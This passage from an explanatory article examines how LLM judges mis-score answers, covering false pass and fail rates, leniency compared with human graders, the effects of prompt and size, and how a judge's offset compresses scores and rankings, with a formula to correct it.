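| Qwen 3.8 27B | 66 | 39 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 32 | 42 | 43% |

Sonnet 5 is newer than Haiku and ranks above it in Anthropic's range. The two made the same number of errors, but Sonnet passed more wrong answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient possibly in part because another Gemini model wrote the answers.

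These differences depend on a small number of answers. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of judge, prompt and effort agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the correct label. They labelled the other 47 answers by hand, and these accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. The method also misses any leniency that nearly all the judges share, because an incomplete answer that nearly all of them pass is labelled correct.

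The prompt changed the balance of errors more than it changed accuracy. Replacing a minimal prompt with long instructions and examples cut the ten judges' false passes by a quarter, from 330 to 249, but tripled their false fails, from 76 to 226. Lower reasoning effort made almost no difference.

Among small judges, errors fall quickly with size. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters on marking answers against a reference. When Qwen3 had to answer in a few words, it failed to give the correct verdict on 32% of items at 0.6 billion parameters, 12% at 4 billion and 10% at 14 billion. If P_+ were the same at every size, the largest model would pass about a third as many wrong answers as the smallest. Telling the best judges to be strict or lenient changed their accuracy by at most about half a point, but accuracy alone wouldn't show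 whether false fails had replaced false passes, as they partly did with the longer prompt above.

### Judges that are stricter than people

GPT-4 Turbo was slightly strict in the trivia study, scoring seven of the nine models lower than people did. The difference was larger on essay questions from the final level of an exam for financial analysts. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) compares a language-model grader with a certified human grader on answers from 23 models. The human grader gave 5.6 points more on average, although the two agreed exactly on about 70% of questions.

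By contrast, the two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters in Tiwari's study mostly scored GPT-2's answers too high. Comparing these studies doesn't isolate the effect of size because their tasks differ, and even one model's strictness can vary between similar tasks. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), both Gemini models marked 9th-grade essays more harshly than people did, but not 12th-grade ones.

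Judges that rank essays about equally well can still differ greatly in how generously they mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared 12 judges on 2,377 essays from two public collections. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, but the most generous judge's marks were 219 points higher than the harshest judge's on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Training can bring a small judge's marks into line with people's. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from two computer-science exams. After training, the models agreed with a pair of human graders at least as well as a human grader did. Changing the prompt was less reliable. On one exam, adding a preamble improved seven models that had marked too generously but made ten others worse.

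### What an offset does to scores and rankings

Adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the formula for the pass rate of a pass/fail judge with fixed error rates also multiplies the true score by P_c. The judge overrates models whose true score is below P_+ and underrates those above it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, which gives a P_c of 0.60 and a P_+ of 0.75. This judge would give a score of 48% to a model that is right 30% of the time and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. It ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 36.

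Llama 3.1 8B's trivia scores fit this pattern closely. With a P_+ of 0.82, it should overrate the weaker models and underrate those that people score above 82%. It gave 60% to a model that people scored at 56%, and 89% to one that people scored at 91.5%. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that every model overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the strongest when giving numerical marks.

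A developer who knows both error rates can correct the distortion. In the 30% and 10% example, subtracting 0.30 from the reported 0.84 and dividing by 0.60 gives the true 0.90. The division also enlarges any sampling error by two thirds. Jain and colleagues estimated their judges' error rates using human labels for five models, and could then predict the share of a sixth model's feedback that was valid to within 1.2 points.

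This correction assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model, but that assumption fails if the models make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first model's 40 errors all name the wrong thing, while the second model's include 20 that name the wrong thing and 20 that are incomplete. A judge that passes every right answer and catches each kind of error at the same rate as Llama 3 70B would pass about 61 of the first model's answers and about 76 of the second's.

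Similarly, in the trivia study, people scored the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B almost equally, at 56.0% and 56.5%. Even Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges that agree best with people, gave them 55.5% and 64.75%, a lead of about 9 points for the 13B model.

Replacing the judge can also change the offset. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of judge versions, and the average marks shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a developer scores last year's model with one version and this year's with another, the newer model may seem better or worse only because the judge has changed.
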